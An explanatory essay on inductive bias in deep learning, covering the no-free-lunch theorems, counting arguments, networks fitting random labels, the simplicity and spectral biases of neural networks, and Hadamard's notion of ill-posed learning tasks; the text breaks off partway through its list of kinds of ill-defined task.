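# Weak inductive biases in deep learning and the use of very large datasets to settle ill-defined tasks

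## Why learning from examples needs an inductive bias

In machine learning, a program works out a rule from examples, whereas in ordinary programming a person writes the rule. The examples are finite, and many different rules agree with them. The program's inductive bias is whatever leads it to one of these rules over the others. Deep networks, the models behind current image classifiers and language models, have weak inductive biases, which means they exclude very few rules before training. Developers make up for this with very large datasets, often on tasks where nobody has stated exactly which rule they want. How far data can compensate for a weak bias depends on what a finite set of examples can determine.

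### Learning as the choice of a function

*Bias in Machine Learning* (Hellström, Dignum and Bensch, 2020) gives the example of a bank that wants to automate its loan decisions. The bank needs a function, which is a rule that assigns an output to each input. Each input x lists an applicant's features, such as income and credit history, and each output y, called the label, is 1 for "accept" or 0 for "reject". The bank has a record of past cases and wants a function that also gives suitable answers for new applicants. Infinitely many functions match any such record perfectly. One of them stores the past cases and answers 0 for everyone else, so it would reject every new applicant, regardless of their features.

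Any function that fits the examples is a candidate function. Before training, the designer chooses a hypothesis space, the set of all functions that the model can represent, such as all straight lines or everything that a network of a certain size can compute. Training is the search through this space for a function with a low loss, a number that measures how badly the outputs match the labels. A common loss is the sum of squared errors, L(f) = Σ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)².

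A low training loss is little evidence that a function will do well on new cases, since a function that merely memorises the training examples has a loss of zero. Practitioners therefore hold back a test set, drawn at random from the same source as the training data. If a function chosen without using the test set does well on it, that is good evidence that the function will do well on further cases from the same source, but much weaker evidence about cases from elsewhere.

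A deep network is a function made of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, forms weighted sums of them, applies a simple non-linear function to each sum and passes the results to the next layer. The layout of the layers (the architecture) fixes the hypothesis space, and each setting of the weights, of which there may be billions, picks out one function in it. Training usually starts from random weights. The program computes the loss L on a small batch of examples and works out, for every weight w, the slope ∂L/∂w, the rate at which the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. It then changes each weight by a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, w ← w − η·∂L/∂w, where η is the learning rate, and repeats this with a new batch, often many thousands of times. This procedure is called gradient descent. Hellström and colleagues point out that the learning rate, the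 batch size and when training stops all affect which function comes out. The bias of a deep network therefore comes from its training procedure as well as its architecture.

### Counting the functions that remain

If there are n possible inputs and k possible labels, there are kⁿ functions from inputs to labels. A training set that gives the labels of m inputs leaves the other n − m labels open, so k^(n−m) functions still fit. For any input outside the training set, each of the k labels is consistent with exactly k^(n−m−1) of these functions. The training data therefore reduce the number of candidate functions by a factor of k^m without narrowing down the label of any unseen input. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) builds its account of learning on this result.

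Their example has 19 inputs and 19 labels, both numbered from 0 to 18. In the three observations given, input 4 has label 4, input 8 has label 8, and input 11 has label 11. Most people would use the rule f(x) = x to predict that input 0 has label 0. But 19^16 functions (about 288 quintillion) fit the three observations. Of these, 19^15 (about 15 quintillion) give input 0 the label 0, and the same number give it each of the other 18 labels.

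One of the rivals is easy to write down:

f(x) = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11), taking the remainder after division by 19.

The added product is zero at each of the three observed inputs, so the rule fits the data as well as f(x) = x does. At input 0, however, it gives 9 instead of 0. More generally, adding a function that is zero at every training input to any rule that fits the data produces another rule that fits.

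Restricting the hypothesis space helps only if the restriction is severe, and the result then depends on which restriction one chose. The sizes in this table come from Ebtekar and colleagues, and the last two columns follow from them by elementary algebra modulo 19.

| Hypothesis space | Functions in it | Candidates left after three observations | Label for input 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All functions | 19^19 | 19^16 | Every label, equally often |
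| Polynomials of degree three or less | 130,321 | 19 | Every label, once each |
| Straight lines | 361 | 1 | 0 |
| Cubics that begin x³ − 4x² | 361 | 1 | 9 |

Going from all functions to cubics, in the second row, removes all but a vanishing fraction of the possibilities but leaves the label of input 0 completely undetermined. The spaces in the last two rows are the same size, and both determine the label, but they give opposite answers. The fourth space takes its leading terms from the rival rule, but a learner that has only the three observations has no grounds to reject it for that. If the true rule is the cubic one, the fourth space is right and the straight lines fail. Preferring low degree is not a safe rule either, because it does very badly on a rule such as "answer 0 below 10 and answer 10 from there on", which most people would also think simple.

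Standard learning theory does not determine which hypothesis space to choose. Its usual guarantees bound the gap between training error and test error in terms of the size or flexibility of the space. Ebtekar and colleagues show that, for several such measures, shifting or relabeling every function in a space by a fixed rule leaves the measure unchanged. A small space protects against overfitting, where a function fits the training data and fails on new cases, but not against underfitting, where the space contains no good function.

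Without an inductive bias, testing functions on held-out inputs does not help predict the labels of other inputs either. If someone draws functions at random from the 19^16 candidates and checks each against five held-out inputs, a candidate passes with probability 1 in 19^5, or about one in 2.5 million. After a few million draws one will probably pass, but its labels on the remaining 11 inputs are still random. The test has only added five observations. Similarly, if a statistician gives every function the same prior probability and updates on the data by Bayes' rule, each possible label of an unseen input keeps its probability of 1/k, however many other inputs are observed.

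### What the no-free-lunch theorems prove

Results of this kind are called no-free-lunch theorems. David Wolpert published the first for learning from labelled examples in the 1990s, and Schaffer followed in 1994 with a version he called a conservation law. In the simplest form, with two labels and averaging equally over all functions, every learning algorithm has an expected error of 1/2 on inputs outside the training set, the same as a coin toss.

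Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, illustrate this with a breakfast example. Each morning for three days, someone predicts whether the oatmeal will be tasty, using only the results of previous days. There are 8 possible histories and 128 possible prediction methods. Each method makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three histories, two mistakes in three histories, and three mistakes in one. A method that expects yesterday's result to repeat therefore has the same record as one that always expects the reverse.

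The theorem is correct, but researchers dispute its equal weighting of all functions. Rao and colleagues objected in 1995 that this weighting assumes a universe in which learning is impossible, so it is unsurprising that all algorithms perform equally well there. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, answers that he used the equal weights to compare algorithms, not to describe the world. He argues that an algorithm's performance depends on how well it is aligned with the problems it meets, and that knowing real problems are unevenly distributed is not enough to identify which algorithm suits them. He also averages over all possible distributions of problems and again finds that no algorithm does better than another on average.

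Sterkenburg and Grünwald are not persuaded by that last step, since the equal weighting of distributions is as open to question as the equal weighting of functions. They prefer a weaker statement that needs no weights, namely that any algorithm that draws conclusions from data alone does badly in some situation where another algorithm does well. This version also covers the kind of error that an ordinary test set measures, where some test inputs may have appeared in training. In the textbook form that they cite, if the training set covers no more than half the possible inputs, every algorithm has some problem on which its expected error is at least a quarter, while another algorithm makes no errors.

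The weaker statement is enough here. It shows that every learner must have a bias and that every bias fails on some problems. It does not show which bias to have, and it gives no reason to think that all algorithms do equally well in practice. Wolpert has expressly denied claiming that they do.

Wolpert's most provocative example concerns cross-validation, which holds back parts of the training data in turn and chooses the method with the lowest error on them. Anti-cross-validation chooses the method with the highest error. Nobody would use it, yet the two procedures perform equally well on average over all functions. Wolpert concludes that trust in held-out data is itself a bias, one that hardly anybody debates and that nobody has managed to state as an explicit assumption about the world. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that cross-validation takes both the data and a chosen set of models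 as inputs, and that learning theory does justify it relative to that choice, though even on their view the choice comes from outside the data.

### Why past experience cannot supply the first bias

Straight lines and smooth curves have worked well on thousands of earlier problems. Inferring that they will work on the next one is itself a case of learning from examples, with whole problems in place of single inputs, so this inference also needs an inductive bias.

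Ebtekar and colleagues make the point exact by applying the counting argument a second time. Consider a sequence of N problems, each with its own function from n inputs to k labels, and suppose, generously, that the learner is given the first m functions in full. Treat each function as a single label with kⁿ possible values. Then k^((N−m)n) sequences of functions are consistent with what the learner has been given, and they divide evenly among the kⁿ possibilities for the next function. Even if f(x) = x had been the right answer to a thousand problems with 19 inputs and 19 labels, all 19^19 functions would still be equally represented among the possibilities for problem 1,001.

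Evolution also needs an inductive bias, so natural selection alone can't explain our good sense about patterns. In the paper's toy model, each creature in an infinite population computes some fixed function on the 19 inputs, and each day only the creatures that output the day's input unchanged survive. After days with inputs 4, 8 and 11, every survivor handles those three correctly. But if the first generation was a uniform sample of all functions, the survivors do no better than chance on a new input on day four. For selection to produce creatures that generalise, the starting population must already contain more of the functions that generalise than a uniform sample would, as it might when simple molecular machinery forms more easily than complicated machinery.

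In 1748, David Hume made the underlying point that it is circular to use past success to justify the belief that the future will resemble the past. Lauc (2018), in *How Gruesome are the No-free-lunch Theorems for Machine Learning?*, thinks that the theorems correspond more closely to a later puzzle of Nelson Goodman's, and the example with 19 labels supports this view. The two rival rules extend different patterns in the past data into the future, so assuming that the future resembles the past gives no reason to prefer one over the other.

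Researchers dispute how much this matters in practice. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, argued that a single universal bias towards simplicity could serve in every interesting domain. Goldblum, Finzi, Rowan and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, hold that the problems people care about share a great deal of structure, that the biases of neural networks match this structure, and that the theorems may therefore place no real limit on machine learning. Ebtekar and colleagues do not contest the match, but they object that the evidence for it consists of past successes, so the argument just given applies to it too. They propose favouring predictors that a short program can reach from the information already at hand. The predictions may still be wrong, but the proposal guarantees that no realistic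 rival will do much better. Both sides can be right. A developer with a familiar kind of problem can reasonably rely on the record of neural networks, but someone who wants assurance about a new kind of problem has to say what it shares with the old ones, which they cannot learn from any amount of old data.

The result applies only to a system's first bias, which has to come from somewhere other than the examples. The system can still improve that bias through experience.

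### Three meanings of "bias"

The modern use of the term goes back to Tom Mitchell's 1980 paper *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations*. Gordon and desJardins quote his definition of a bias as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from strict consistency with the examples. This includes both hard biases, which exclude functions from the hypothesis space, and soft biases, which prefer some functions but leave the others available. *Machine Decisions and Human Consequences* (2018) gives the example of a spam filter, where restricting the filter to linear combinations of word frequencies is a hard bias and favouring simple decision rules is a soft one.

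The difference between a hard and a soft bias matters when the bias is wrong. *The Technology of Outrage* (2024) describes a model that can only represent straight lines, y = Ax + B, applied to data from the curve y = x². More data cannot fix the model, because the right function is not in the set of functions it can represent. With a soft bias, enough examples can in principle overrule the preference. Designers do not always know which biases they have built in. When researchers report that an architecture works well on one kind of data and poorly on another, they are often seeing the effect of an unintended bias.

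Statisticians use the word "bias" for a different quantity. If training were repeated many times, each time on a fresh sample from the same source, the learner's guesses for a given input would vary. Their average minus the true value is the statistical bias, and their spread around that average is the variance. The weaker a learner's inductive bias, the more its guesses depend on the data. A learner that ignores its data and always answers 7 has the strongest possible inductive bias and no variance. Its statistical bias is zero where the true answer is 7 and may be large elsewhere. *How to Shift Bias* shows, for a simple model of learning, that a strong and correct inductive bias minimizes the statistical bias and a strong and incorrect one maximizes it. With no inductive bias, the statistical bias is small but the guesses vary a good deal.

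The third meaning of bias is social bias, the sense used in newspapers. *Survey of Social Bias in Vision-Language Models* (2023) defines it as disproportionate weight for or against a thing, person or group, usually in a way that people consider unfair. The word is a criticism in this sense, but not in the other two. Hellström and colleagues conclude that biases in how a model is made may or may not lead to social bias in the result, and that their influence is sometimes good and sometimes bad. If the bank's loan officers unfairly turned down one group of applicants for years, a network with a weak inductive bias and plenty of records can learn to predict their decisions very accurately. Its statistical bias, measured against those decisions, may be close to zero, and it will keep turning down the same group.

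## What deep networks can fit and what they prefer

The claim that deep networks have a weak inductive bias can mean that they exclude few functions, that they contain little knowledge of the domain, or that they have no strong preferences among the functions that fit the data. The evidence supports the first two claims and contradicts the third. Here, preferring one function to another means only that training produces it more often when both fit the data.

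Deep networks start with little knowledge of the tasks they learn. In a fully connected network, every unit takes a weighted sum of everything in the layer below, so an image enters as a plain list of numbers, with no information about which pixels are neighbours. Rearranging the pixels of every image in the same way would not affect how well the network learns the task. Convolutional networks, a common design for images, do build in a few facts, mainly that nearby pixels belong together and that a pattern can appear anywhere in the picture, but neither fact helps to tell a cat from a dog.

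### Universal approximation

Universal approximation theorems state that a large enough network can come as close as one likes to any continuous function on a bounded range of inputs. For a single input x, the construction is short. Many networks use the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), as the non-linear function in each layer (the activation function). Three of these units make a tent:

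t(x) = ReLU(x − a + h) − 2·ReLU(x − a) + ReLU(x − a − h).

A tent function is zero up to a − h, rises in a straight line to a peak of height h at x = a, and falls back to zero at a + h. Weighted tents spaced h apart can add up to a zigzag line through any chosen set of points at that spacing. With enough narrow tents, the zigzag can follow any continuous curve as closely as required.

The theorems establish that suitable weights exist, but not whether gradient descent will find them or what the network will do on inputs between the examples. People often cite universal approximation as the reason that networks work well. Ebtekar and colleagues call this misleading, because kernel methods (which predict from the similarity between inputs) and even histograms have the same property. A histogram can approximate any continuous function by cutting the input range into bins and storing an average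 label for each. But a small colour image of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers, and cutting the range of each into just two gives 2^3072 bins. Almost all of them would be empty whatever the size of the dataset, and the histogram has no stored average to predict from when an image falls into an empty bin.

### Networks trained on random labels

A theorem about networks of unlimited size might not apply to the networks that people train. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2017) therefore tested ordinary image classifiers directly. They used CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images in ten classes, and replaced every training label with a random one, so that a photograph of a horse might be labelled "ship". Then they trained several standard networks on the result, with the same settings they had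 used for the true labels. Zhang and colleagues report that the networks had between 24 and 179 parameters for every training image.

The networks fitted the random labels perfectly. Once the loss began to fall, it fell quickly, and the learning rate did not need adjusting. Zhang and colleagues also shuffled the pixels of each image in a different random order, which left nothing a person would recognise, and the networks could fit those images too.

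The networks trained on random labels had an error of 90% on the test images, the same as guessing among ten classes. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) explains that they could hardly have done better, because the random labels have no relation to the labels of the test images. When the researchers randomised only some of the labels, the test error rose with the share of random ones. The textbook adds that, since gradient descent drives the training loss to zero whether or not there is anything to learn, a proof that training converges may give no information about how well the network will do on new cases.

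There are 10^50,000 ways to label 50,000 images with ten classes. The researchers chose labellings at random from this set, so success would have been very unlikely unless the networks could fit nearly all of them. The networks' hypothesis spaces are therefore very permissive, which undermines some standard guarantees of learning theory. Rademacher complexity, a common measure of flexibility, measures how well a class of functions can fit random labels. A class that fits them perfectly gets the worst possible score, and the guarantee based on that score is then too weak to be useful.

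The networks do prefer some functions to others. When trained on the true labels with the same settings, they classify most test images correctly. The true labels leave exactly as many candidate functions as the random ones do, so if training were equally likely to pick any candidate, the test error would be 90% with the true labels too, by the same counting as in the example with 19 labels. Something in the architecture or the training procedure must therefore favour the functions that do well on the test images.

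### A polynomial with a soft bias

Zhang and colleagues concluded that nobody had yet found a precise formal measure by which such enormous models are simple. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, replies that such measures are decades old, and that much simpler models than networks can fit noise and still generalise. His main example is a polynomial,

f(x) = w₀ + w₁x + w₂x² + … + w_J x^J,

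where the order J may be large. A hard bias would fix J at 1 or 2. Wilson keeps J large and adds a penalty to the loss:

loss = (misfit to the data) + Σ γʲwⱼ², with γ > 1.

The factor γʲ penalizes higher-order terms more heavily. The model can use all of them, but it uses them only as much as needed to fit the data.

For example, suppose that J = 3 and γ = 10, that the data are (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1), and that we weight the misfit so heavily that the curve must pass through every point. The straight line f(x) = x fits with a penalty of 10, and the curve f(x) = x³ fits with a penalty of 1,000. The fit with the lowest penalty, 9.9, is about 0.99x + 0.01x³, so training returns something very close to the straight line and predicts about 2.06 at x = 2. If we then add a fourth point, (2, 8), a model restricted to straight lines cannot fit the data. The penalised cubic switches to f(x) = x³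 despite its higher penalty, because it is the only cubic through all four points.

Wilson compares ordinary polynomials of order 2 and 15 with a penalised polynomial of order 15 on three problems, using training sets of various sizes. The penalised model does as well as or better than the other two in every case. A penalised polynomial of order 150 fits a reasonable curve to structured data and also passes through every point of pure noise, just as the image classifiers did. Wilson also reproduces the CIFAR-10 result with a Gaussian process, a method that starts from a probability distribution over functions and updates it on the data. The Gaussian process fits partly randomised labels without error and still classifies test images reasonably well, though its accuracy falls as the share of wrong labels grows.

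These examples show that a model can be able to fit anything and still have a strong preference, but not that deep networks have the same kind of preference as the polynomial. The polynomial's preference comes from a penalty that someone wrote into the loss, whereas most of a network's preference is implicit, and researchers have to identify it by experiment.

Developers can also add explicit soft biases to a network. Glowacki (2026), in *Softly Induced Functional Simplicity*, trained networks to tell two kinds of particle jet apart, with and without a penalty for outputs that change when the observer's speed changes. On ordinary test data, accuracy was about equal, at 94.0% with the penalty and 94.2% without. On jets from a particle absent from training but similar to one in it, accuracy was 78.4% with the penalty and 76.6% without, a modest gain based on three training runs for each version.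 On jets from a less similar particle, both versions were close to chance.

### Which functions random weights produce

One way to find a network's implicit preference is to study it without training. In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) study the map from each setting of the weights to the function the network computes. Many settings can give the same function. If one function corresponds to a far larger region of weight space than another, a search through that space is more likely to end at the first function, other things being equal.

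Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023; journal version 2025) measured this in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, using functions that take seven binary digits as input and return 0 or 1. There are 128 possible inputs and so 2^128 such functions, about 3 × 10^38. The network had ten layers of 40 units, enough to express all of these functions. The team drew 100 million random settings of the weights and recorded which function each one produced.

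To measure a function's complexity, they wrote its 128 outputs in a fixed order as a string of zeros and ones. The ideal measure is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints the string. No algorithm can compute it in general, so they used a substitute based on Lempel-Ziv compression, which common file-compression programs use. This substitute gives a low value to strings full of repeated patterns. They report that other measures give similar results.

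If every function were equally likely, each would have a probability of about 3 × 10^−39, and 100 million draws would almost certainly never produce the same function twice. With random weights, some functions came up again and again, and they were simple ones. The probability P(f) of a function with complexity K(f) roughly obeyed

P(f) ≲ 2^(−aK(f) + b),

where a and b are constants. This is an upper limit. A simple function may still be rare, but a complex one cannot be common.

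The formula has some theoretical support. Valle-Pérez and colleagues draw on a result in algorithmic information theory about maps that have a short description, as the map from weights to functions does. If such a map favours some outputs, the result implies that the probabilities should follow this pattern, but it does not prove that the map favours any. Ebtekar and colleagues point to a more concrete mechanism. In wide networks, functions that much narrower networks can also compute provably occupy disproportionately large regions of weight space. Roughly speaking, a function that needs only a few units leaves many ways to set the rest.

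### What happens when the preference is weaker

Networks favour simple functions, but some other property could explain why they generalise. To change this preference while keeping the architecture, Mingard and colleagues replaced the ReLU with tanh, an S-shaped function, and varied the spread of the random starting weights. A wide spread puts the network into a chaotic regime, in which small changes in the input grow from layer to layer, and weakens its preference for simple functions.

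They trained each network on 64 of the 128 inputs until it made no errors, then tested it on the other 64. For each of several target functions, they repeated this from 1,000 random starting points. On simple targets, the network with the wide spread of weights did significantly worse than the one with the narrow spread. It typically learned functions more complex than the target, while the network with the narrow spread typically learned simpler ones. Both did badly on very complex targets. A learner that chose uniformly at random among the 2^64 functions that fit the training data did no better than chance on any target.

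Even the weakened preference made the simplest functions about 10^25 times as probable as the average function. This was not enough to offset the number of complex functions, which grows like 2^K with complexity K. A preference that falls as 2^−K just cancels this growth, so the network is about equally likely to produce a function at any level of complexity. If the preference falls slightly more slowly, complex functions take over. At 2^(−0.9K), for example, a particular function of complexity 100 would still be 2^90 times less likely than one of complexity 0, but the 2^100 functions at that level would together be about a thousand times as likely as the simple one.

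Changing the spread of the weights also changes how sensitive a network is to its inputs and how training proceeds, so this comparison alone does not isolate the preference for simplicity. A second test is more persuasive. A function that is wrong on a fraction ε of all inputs fits m random examples with probability (1 − ε)^m. Mingard and colleagues multiplied this factor, which depends only on the data, by the probability of each level of complexity in untrained networks. The product closely predicted the complexity of the functions that training found, for several targets and training set sizes.

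The same pattern appeared when the team trained fully connected networks on 5,000 photographs from CIFAR-10 and 1,000 handwritten digits from MNIST. Test error rose as they widened the spread of the starting weights or added layers, both of which push a tanh network towards the chaotic regime. When they randomised a quarter or half of the digit labels, which makes the target more complex, the advantage of the more strongly biased networks shrank. These systems are too large for the full calculation, so the evidence here is an analogy with the small case. Mingard and colleagues do not claim to explain why one good architecture beats another, and they expect that much of the recent progress in large language models comes from biases well beyond simplicity.

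It is still unclear how much of the preference comes from gradient descent. Wilson cites experiments in which researchers repeatedly drew random weights and kept the first setting with a low loss. The resulting networks generalised about as well as trained ones. He concludes that the optimiser's biases can help but are not necessary for respectable results. This agrees with the success of the predictions from untrained networks. Guessing weights takes far too much computation to be a practical method.

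### Low frequencies first

Other experiments track this preference during training. Any reasonable function of one variable is a sum of waves, and the slow, low-frequency waves give its broad shape. Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018), in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, trained networks on sums of sine waves and measured how well they matched each wave. The networks fitted the slow waves first, even when the amplitudes rose from 0.1 for the slowest wave to 1 for the fastest. Random changes to the weights also damaged the slow waves much less, which suggests that representing a fast wave requires precise coordination among many weights.

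Researchers call this tendency the spectral bias. *On the Activation Function Dependence of the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (2022) defines it precisely, using the difference between the network's function after t training steps and the function that best fits the data. This difference is a sum Σ αᵢ(t)φᵢ, where the φᵢ are waves in order of increasing frequency. The spectral bias is the claim that αᵢ(t) shrinks faster for low frequencies. It is a soft bias, since the network still learns high-frequency waves if training continues and fitting the data requires them. *Spectral methods* (2026) credits two groups with finding the effect at the same time, and reports that later work derived it mathematically for some architectures from an approximation of how networks train.

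*Spectral Bias in Practice* (Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs, 2021) introduced ways to measure spectral bias in modern image classifiers, which are trained on photographs rather than sums of sine waves. Frequency here means how quickly the output changes as the input image changes. The bias appeared on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a much larger collection. But changes to training that improved accuracy on CIFAR-10 tended to produce functions with higher frequencies overall and lower ones close to the examples of each class. Good classifiers seem to be smooth around typical images and to change sharply elsewhere, so making a classifier smoother everywhere would not always improve it.

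The bias is often a problem in scientific computing, where engineers train networks to solve differential equations whose solutions combine broad trends with fine oscillations. *On understanding and overcoming spectral biases of deep neural network learning methods* (2025) reports that networks have significant difficulty with such solutions, and notes that conventional iterative solvers have the opposite bias. The effect also appears with quasi-Newton optimisers, so it is not specific to plain gradient descent.

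### Tasks that the preference does not suit

Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a preference for simple functions is always useful in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*. Earlier work had traced much of this preference to the ReLU activation function, so they let a program search for a better one for each dataset. Each candidate was a chain of short line segments that could take almost any shape. An inner loop trained a small network with the current candidate, and an outer loop adjusted the candidate to improve accuracy on held-out data. They measured the complexity of the trained network's function by adding up how much its output rose and fell along straight lines between training examples.

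The search brought almost no improvement on four classical image datasets. When it started from a ReLU, it ended at a smooth variant very close to one already widely used. Researchers had apparently tuned their networks to image classification by trial and error over the years.

Learned activations helped more on other tasks. When networks had to predict the class of the same images as a number on a scale, instead of choosing one of ten options, those with learned activations did clearly better and computed more complex functions. On 16 tabular datasets, plain ReLU networks generally did worse than decision trees, and learned activations closed the gap. In such tables, a small change in an input, such as the day of the week, can change the answer abruptly, and a bias toward smooth functions makes these jumps hard to learn. The best level of complexity varied between tables.

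The largest differences came from 22 algorithmic tasks, such as addition with a remainder, where the correct answer repeats as the inputs grow. ReLU networks averaged 19.9% accuracy, compared with 61.5% for networks using an activation learned from all the tasks together. The second figure is somewhat inflated because the search had tuned the activation on these same tasks, but it still shows that networks of this size can do better than the ReLU networks did. Teney and colleagues used small fully connected networks throughout and leave open whether larger designs already avoid the problem. They suggest that the first layer of a language model, which assigns each word fragment its own list of learned numbers, may allow abrupt changes that the later layers would not easily produce.

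Standard networks do not consistently prefer simple rules. In *A Neural Anisotropic View of Underspecification in Deep Learning*, Ortiz-Jimenez, Modas and colleagues (2021) divided the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two groups of five and gave every image a fourth channel alongside red, green and blue. The new channel held noise plus a faint fixed pattern, which was added for one group and subtracted for the other. A linear rule on this channel separates the two groups perfectly, whereas recognising the objects in the photograph is far more complicated and less accurate.

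A fully connected network always used the linear rule, but two convolutional networks, LeNet and ResNet-18, used it only for some patterns. An untrained network's output reacts strongly to some input patterns and hardly at all to others, and the team ranked the patterns by this sensitivity. The convolutional networks relied on the fourth channel when its pattern ranked near the top. When the pattern ranked lower, they ignored the channel and classified the photographs instead, which lowered their test accuracy.

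Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues take this as a counterexample to the simplicity bias. One could defend the bias by saying that the linear rule is simple as a formula over pixels but not when built from the operations of a convolutional network. This defence makes the claim nearly empty. Ebtekar and colleagues note that any preference counts as a preference for simplicity in some description language, because one can always choose a language that gives the favoured functions the shortest codes. The claim can be tested only if researchers fix the measure of complexity before looking at what the network does. Mingard and colleagues do this, so their result is meaningful, but it concerns that measure and fully connected networks, and it does not automatically extend to other architectures.

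Ebtekar and colleagues also object to soft biases as a general solution. A model that can represent everything will not underfit, but whether it overfits depends on whether its preference suits the problem. In Wilson's polynomial, the penalty helps if the truth is mostly low-order and hurts if it is a pure tenth-order term, at least until there are enough data to outweigh the penalty. By the no-free-lunch theorems, every learner faces some problems that its preference does not suit, and experiments by Teney and colleagues show that for standard networks these include ordinary tables of data.

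### The sense in which the bias is weak

Deep networks have weak inductive biases in the sense that they rule out few solutions and contain little knowledge of the subject at hand. But they can still strongly prefer some solutions to others, and these preferences don't necessarily fade as networks grow. Wilson cites evidence that larger trained networks compress to smaller files than small ones do, and that larger language models generate simpler sequences. The reason is still unclear, but a bigger network can apparently have both a larger hypothesis space and a stronger soft bias.

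These preferences concern a function's form, not what it predicts. For the bank that automates its loan decisions, a preference for simple functions is very useful because it steers training away from memorising. It helps much less in choosing between a rule that predicts which applicants will repay and one that predicts which applicants a loan officer would have approved, because both may be smooth, compact functions of the same features. If the two rules agree on nearly all the past cases, the network's bias can't reliably lead training to the one the bank wants.

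## Four ways a learning task can be ill-defined

The bank's records fitted the rule it wanted and another rule about equally well. Mathematicians have long used the term "ill-posed" for problems whose data do not settle the answer, and computer vision researchers were using it in the 1980s, before deep networks were common.

### Well-posed and ill-posed problems

Early in the twentieth century, Jacques Hadamard called a mathematical problem well-posed if a solution exists, if there is only one, and if the solution is stable, meaning that a tiny change in the data changes it only slightly. A problem that fails any of these conditions is ill-posed. *Ill-Posed Problems in Early Vision* (Bertero, Poggio and Torre, 1988) gives the slope of a measured curve as an example of instability. Suppose the measurements contain a small ripple, 0.001·sin(10,000x). The ripple moves each point on the curve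 by at most 0.001, but its slope is 10·cos(10,000x), so it can change the slope of the curve by as much as 10.

Vision tasks often fail the uniqueness condition because many different objects can produce the same image. Poggio and Torre (1984), in *Ill-Posed Problems and Regularization Analysis in Early Vision*, describe vision as inverse optics, since it involves recovering an object from a flat image rather than deriving the image from the object. Poggio, Torre and Koch (1985), in *Computational vision and regularization theory*, propose solving such problems by regularisation, which adds an assumption about what the solution is like.

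For example, suppose someone looks through a small hole and sees a straight vertical edge move to the right at 3 cm per second. The edge may also be sliding upwards at 4 cm per second, or at any other speed, and watching for longer does not help, because sliding along its own length does not change the view. Now suppose the edge belongs to a square, and small detectors along the outline each measure only the movement at right angles to their own side. Detectors on the vertical sides measure 3 cm per second to the right, and those on the horizontal sides measure 4 cm per second upwards.

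One way to get a unique answer is to choose the slowest motion that fits at each point, but then the vertical sides move right, the horizontal sides move up, and the square does not keep its shape. The vision researcher Ellen Hildreth assumed instead that the velocity varies as little as possible along the outline, which gives every point the correct motion of 3 to the right and 4 up. Bertero and colleagues show that, with noise-free measurements, this assumption gives the true motion for any outline that moves without turning, and for a rigid polygon however it moves. They see no reason to expect it to be right in general. Both assumptions give a unique answer, so uniqueness is no evidence that an assumption is true, and they conclude that the physics of the scene has to justify it. They also warn that regularisation can reduce the effects of noise but cannot create information that the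 data lack. Where possible, it is better to collect more data, such as extra views of the same scene.

A program can learn the assumption from examples instead of having it written by hand. The usual method is to find the solution z that minimises ‖Az − y‖² + λ‖Pz‖², where y is the image data, A describes how a scene produces an image, and the second term penalises implausible solutions, much as Wilson's penalty does for polynomials. Poggio and Hurlbert (1984), in *Associative Learning of Standard Regularizing Operators in Early Vision*, pointed out that the best z is then a fixed linear function of y, which a program can learn from enough pairs of images and correct solutions. This early, small case of learning an assumption from data depends on having the correct solutions, which images alone would not supply, however many there were.

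Learning from examples is ill-posed in Hadamard's sense. Uniqueness fails whenever several candidate functions fit the data, as in the example with 19 labels. Existence fails when the same input appears with two different labels, since no function can return both. But a learning problem can meet all three of Hadamard's conditions and still have the wrong solution if the labels record something other than what the developer wants. A more useful classification for developers sorts the ambiguities into four kinds, according to what information would remove them.

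### Kind 1: too few examples

Suppose a café owner wants a program to predict how many croissants customers will want tomorrow. For each past day she has the weekday, the weather forecast and the number of croissants sold. After two weeks she has records for only two Tuesdays and perhaps no wet Saturday, so a great many rules fit the data.

More days of the same kind solve this problem. Suppose that sales on dry Tuesdays vary around a fixed average with a standard deviation of 6, and that the program predicts the average of the n dry Tuesdays so far. Its expected squared error on the next one is

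36 + 36/n.

The second term comes from having too few examples. It is 36 after one dry Tuesday, 9 after four and 0.36 after a hundred. A suitable inductive bias can reduce the number of days needed. If the owner knows that Tuesdays and Wednesdays are alike, she can pool them to get twice as many examples.

### Kind 2: two rules that agree on everything the source produces

A pianist plays in a café only on Friday mornings, and croissants sell well on those days. The rules "expect more customers on Fridays" and "expect more customers when the pianist plays" give the same prediction for every day on record, so ten more years of the same records would not show which is right. If the pianist moves to Thursdays, the two rules give different predictions, and a few Thursdays would show which is right. Asking the customers why they come might also help.

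Economists call this an identification problem. Manski (1992), in *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences*, separates it from the problem of a small sample by asking what a researcher could conclude from a sample of unlimited size. Larger samples make existing conclusions more precise but do not allow new kinds of conclusion. He also shows that assuming a smooth relationship is not enough to make predictions far from the data, because smoothness alone does not specify how close is close enough. When two models fit the data and differ only where there is no data, the data cannot show which is wrong. A researcher can judge which is more plausible, or collect new data where their predictions differ.

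Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, reduces the situation to two inputs, 0 and 1. At input 0, a fresh coin toss decides each label. At input 1, every label is the same, fixed as 0 or 1 by a single coin toss made beforehand. If all the training examples have input 0, the label at input 1 remains a fifty-fifty guess no matter how many examples there are, but one example at input 1 would reveal it. Engineers often define uncertainty due to ignorance as the part that more data would remove, and Young's example shows that this definition must also specify which inputs the data cover.

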